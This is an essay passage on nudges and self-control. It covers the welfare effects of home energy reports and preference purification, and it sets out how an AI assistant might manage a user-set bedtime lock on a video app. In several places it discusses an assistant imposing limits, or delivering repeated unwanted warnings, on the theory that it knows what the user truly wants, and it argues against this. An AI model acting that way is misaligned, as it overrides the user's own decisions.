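Information can also be unwelcome, and researchers seldom measure how unwelcome. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured this for home energy reports, one-page letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. After about 10,000 households in upstate New York had received the reports for a winter, the researchers asked them to choose between another winter of reports and cheques for various amounts. The choices had real consequences, and households could also show that they would give up money to stop the letters.

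Households valued a second year of reports at just under $3 on average, and 34% valued it at zero or less. About 60% valued the reports at less than they cost society to provide, while more than 30% valued them at over twice that cost. These customers were fairly well-off, with average earnings of about $94,400 according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, so the spread might differ elsewhere.

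Households valued the reports at only about 54% of the money the reports would save them on energy, so a report that saved someone $10 worth of gas would be worth $5.40 to them. The difference reflects what the saving required, which might be a colder living room, an afternoon spent on insulation or guilt about the neighbours. Evaluations that count only the energy saved leave these out. In the published version, Allcott and Kessler (2019) still find that the reports do more good than harm, but estimate that the usual method could overstate the total benefit by $620 million.

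Their model also explains why two messages with the same effect on behaviour can have opposite effects on welfare. Suppose one letter corrects a false belief about what heating costs, another makes people ashamed of using it, and both reduce gas use by the same amount. The first helps people get what they already wanted, whereas the second acts like a tax that makes people uncomfortable and raises no revenue. An information-flooding assistant that measured only bedtimes couldn't tell whether its messages had corrected a user's beliefs or made them ashamed.

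Allcott and Kessler propose sending the reports only to households that an algorithm predicts will benefit, which they estimate would double the gain. They considered letting households sign up instead, but few people would make the effort for something worth a few dollars. An assistant that talks with its user every day has less need to guess, because it can ask whether the user wants another weekly summary of late nights and stop if the answer is no.

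### Which self should decide

Asking users what they want isn't enough if they give one answer at noon and another at eleven at night. Economists usually favor the noon answer and, as Laibson notes, leave present bias out when they judge how well off someone is. In his view, even the biased person agrees with this approach for choices that lie entirely in the future.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject the assumption behind this reasoning. It holds that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that correcting psychological errors would reveal them. Infante and colleagues argue that such consistent preferences may not exist. Even with all the facts and no mistakes in reasoning, the bedtime user can want sleep when planning and videos when tired. An economist who calls one of these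 wishes an error is making a value judgement rather than reporting a fact about the user's mind.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reach a related conclusion from psychology. They describe preferences as layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to identity and values. These layers can conflict, and they change as people act. Kanwal and Tran also argue that asking about a preference helps to create it. People judge the same medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Similarly, a user may say yes if an assistant asks at noon, "Do you want to stop wasting your evenings?" but no if it asks, "Do you want to give up your only free hour?", and neither answer is obviously the real one.

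Favoring the planning self may also be unfair, because it gives up nothing at noon while the self at eleven loses the evening. Planners also forget how tired they will be, and they like to think of themselves as people who go to the gym. If the members who expected 9.5 visits could have forced themselves to make them all, some would have been right to complain.

These objections are strong against an assistant that imposes a bedtime because it claims to know what the user truly wants, but weaker against a limit that the user sets. A person can lock the video app without a theory of their inner preferences, just as they can promise to meet a friend without one. In both cases they make a decision and accept that it will be inconvenient later. The critics do show that the decision at noon is one of several choices by the same person, so the person should be able to revise it, and the assistant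 should check whether they still agree with it.

### What companies tell their models

AI companies have begun to write similar ideas into their instructions for models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code they don't want to learn to write. It also discourages needless caveats and moralising that nobody asked for. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells models to voice a concern respectfully when a user's direction seems to conflict with their broader goals, and to leave the final decision to the user.

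An assistant that followed either document could mention the time at 10:55, but it would have trouble justifying a fourth explanation to a user who had understood the first three. The rule about final decisions doesn't settle what to do when the user sets a lock at noon and asks the assistant to remove it at eleven that night. Both are the user's decisions, and if the assistant always follows the later one, it can't hold the user to any commitment. These documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may not behave that way.

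Reflection is also hard to measure if companies ask for ratings only at the end of a conversation. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks users about a chatbot's answer twice. Suppose someone gets travel suggestions from a chatbot and rates the answer. When a booking confirmation later arrives by email, BITE asks whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate the answer differently. It keeps the browsing history from the time in between on the user's computer unless they agree to share it.

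Eight people used BITE for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 conversations. When they changed their trust rating, they mostly lowered it, and they attributed this to checking other sources or seeing how things turned out. Eight people are too few to show how often this happens in general. BITE doesn't treat the later rating as necessarily correct, which is sensible, because someone may rate good advice lower after rain spoils their holiday.

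The same method would suit a bedtime lock. The assistant could ask at noon whether the user wants it, then ask on a few mornings whether they are glad it was on. By morning, the user has been through the evening and is no longer tempted by the videos. Their answer can be wrong too, because they feel the benefit of sleep when the pleasure of watching would already be over. But if a user resents the lock at eleven at night and is still annoyed at breakfast, the assistant has a good reason to suggest removing it.

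### A limit that the user could endorse

The limit should start with the user's own choice. The evidence from the gym and the bank shows that agreement is not enough, because people accept contracts carelessly and set penalties that are too weak. A short trial without any fine would deal with both problems. More than half of the defaults in the Philippines came right after the account opened, so the trial should reveal many bad matches within a week or two, before they have cost the user anything. The assistant should also describe the lock in neutral words and make refusing it as easy as accepting it.

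Changes to the lock should take effect only after a delay, as they did in the phone experiment. If a request made at 11 p.m. takes effect at noon the next day, the acting self loses at most one evening, and the user can undo the decision before the next evening.

The user also needs a way to cancel the lock, because some late nights are worth it. Suppose that on one evening in seven the videos are worth 14 instead of 6, perhaps because a friend is watching the same match. Ignoring present bias, the user gains about 2.9 from the lock on an ordinary night, which is the loss of 4 multiplied by the 73% chance of a lapse. On a special night, they lose 4. The average gain over the week is 1.9 a night, or 2.5 if the user can cancel the lock by noon on the day of the match. Without a way to cancel, the lock would do more harm than good if special evenings made up more than about 42% of the total.

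The exit shouldn't carry a fine, since users who underestimate their temptation would pay it repeatedly. The lock should cover only the video app, so a user with an urgent problem at midnight can still make calls and look things up.

Finally, the limit needs a periodic review, because jobs, health and goals change. The gym members who kept paying for months after their last visit show what happens when an arrangement renews automatically. The assistant could ask once a month, around noon, whether the user still wants the early nights and whether the lock is helping. If the user doesn't reply, ending the lock seems better than continuing a restriction they may no longer want. Anyone who misses it can turn it on again with one tap, although some of the users who need it most will keep putting that off.
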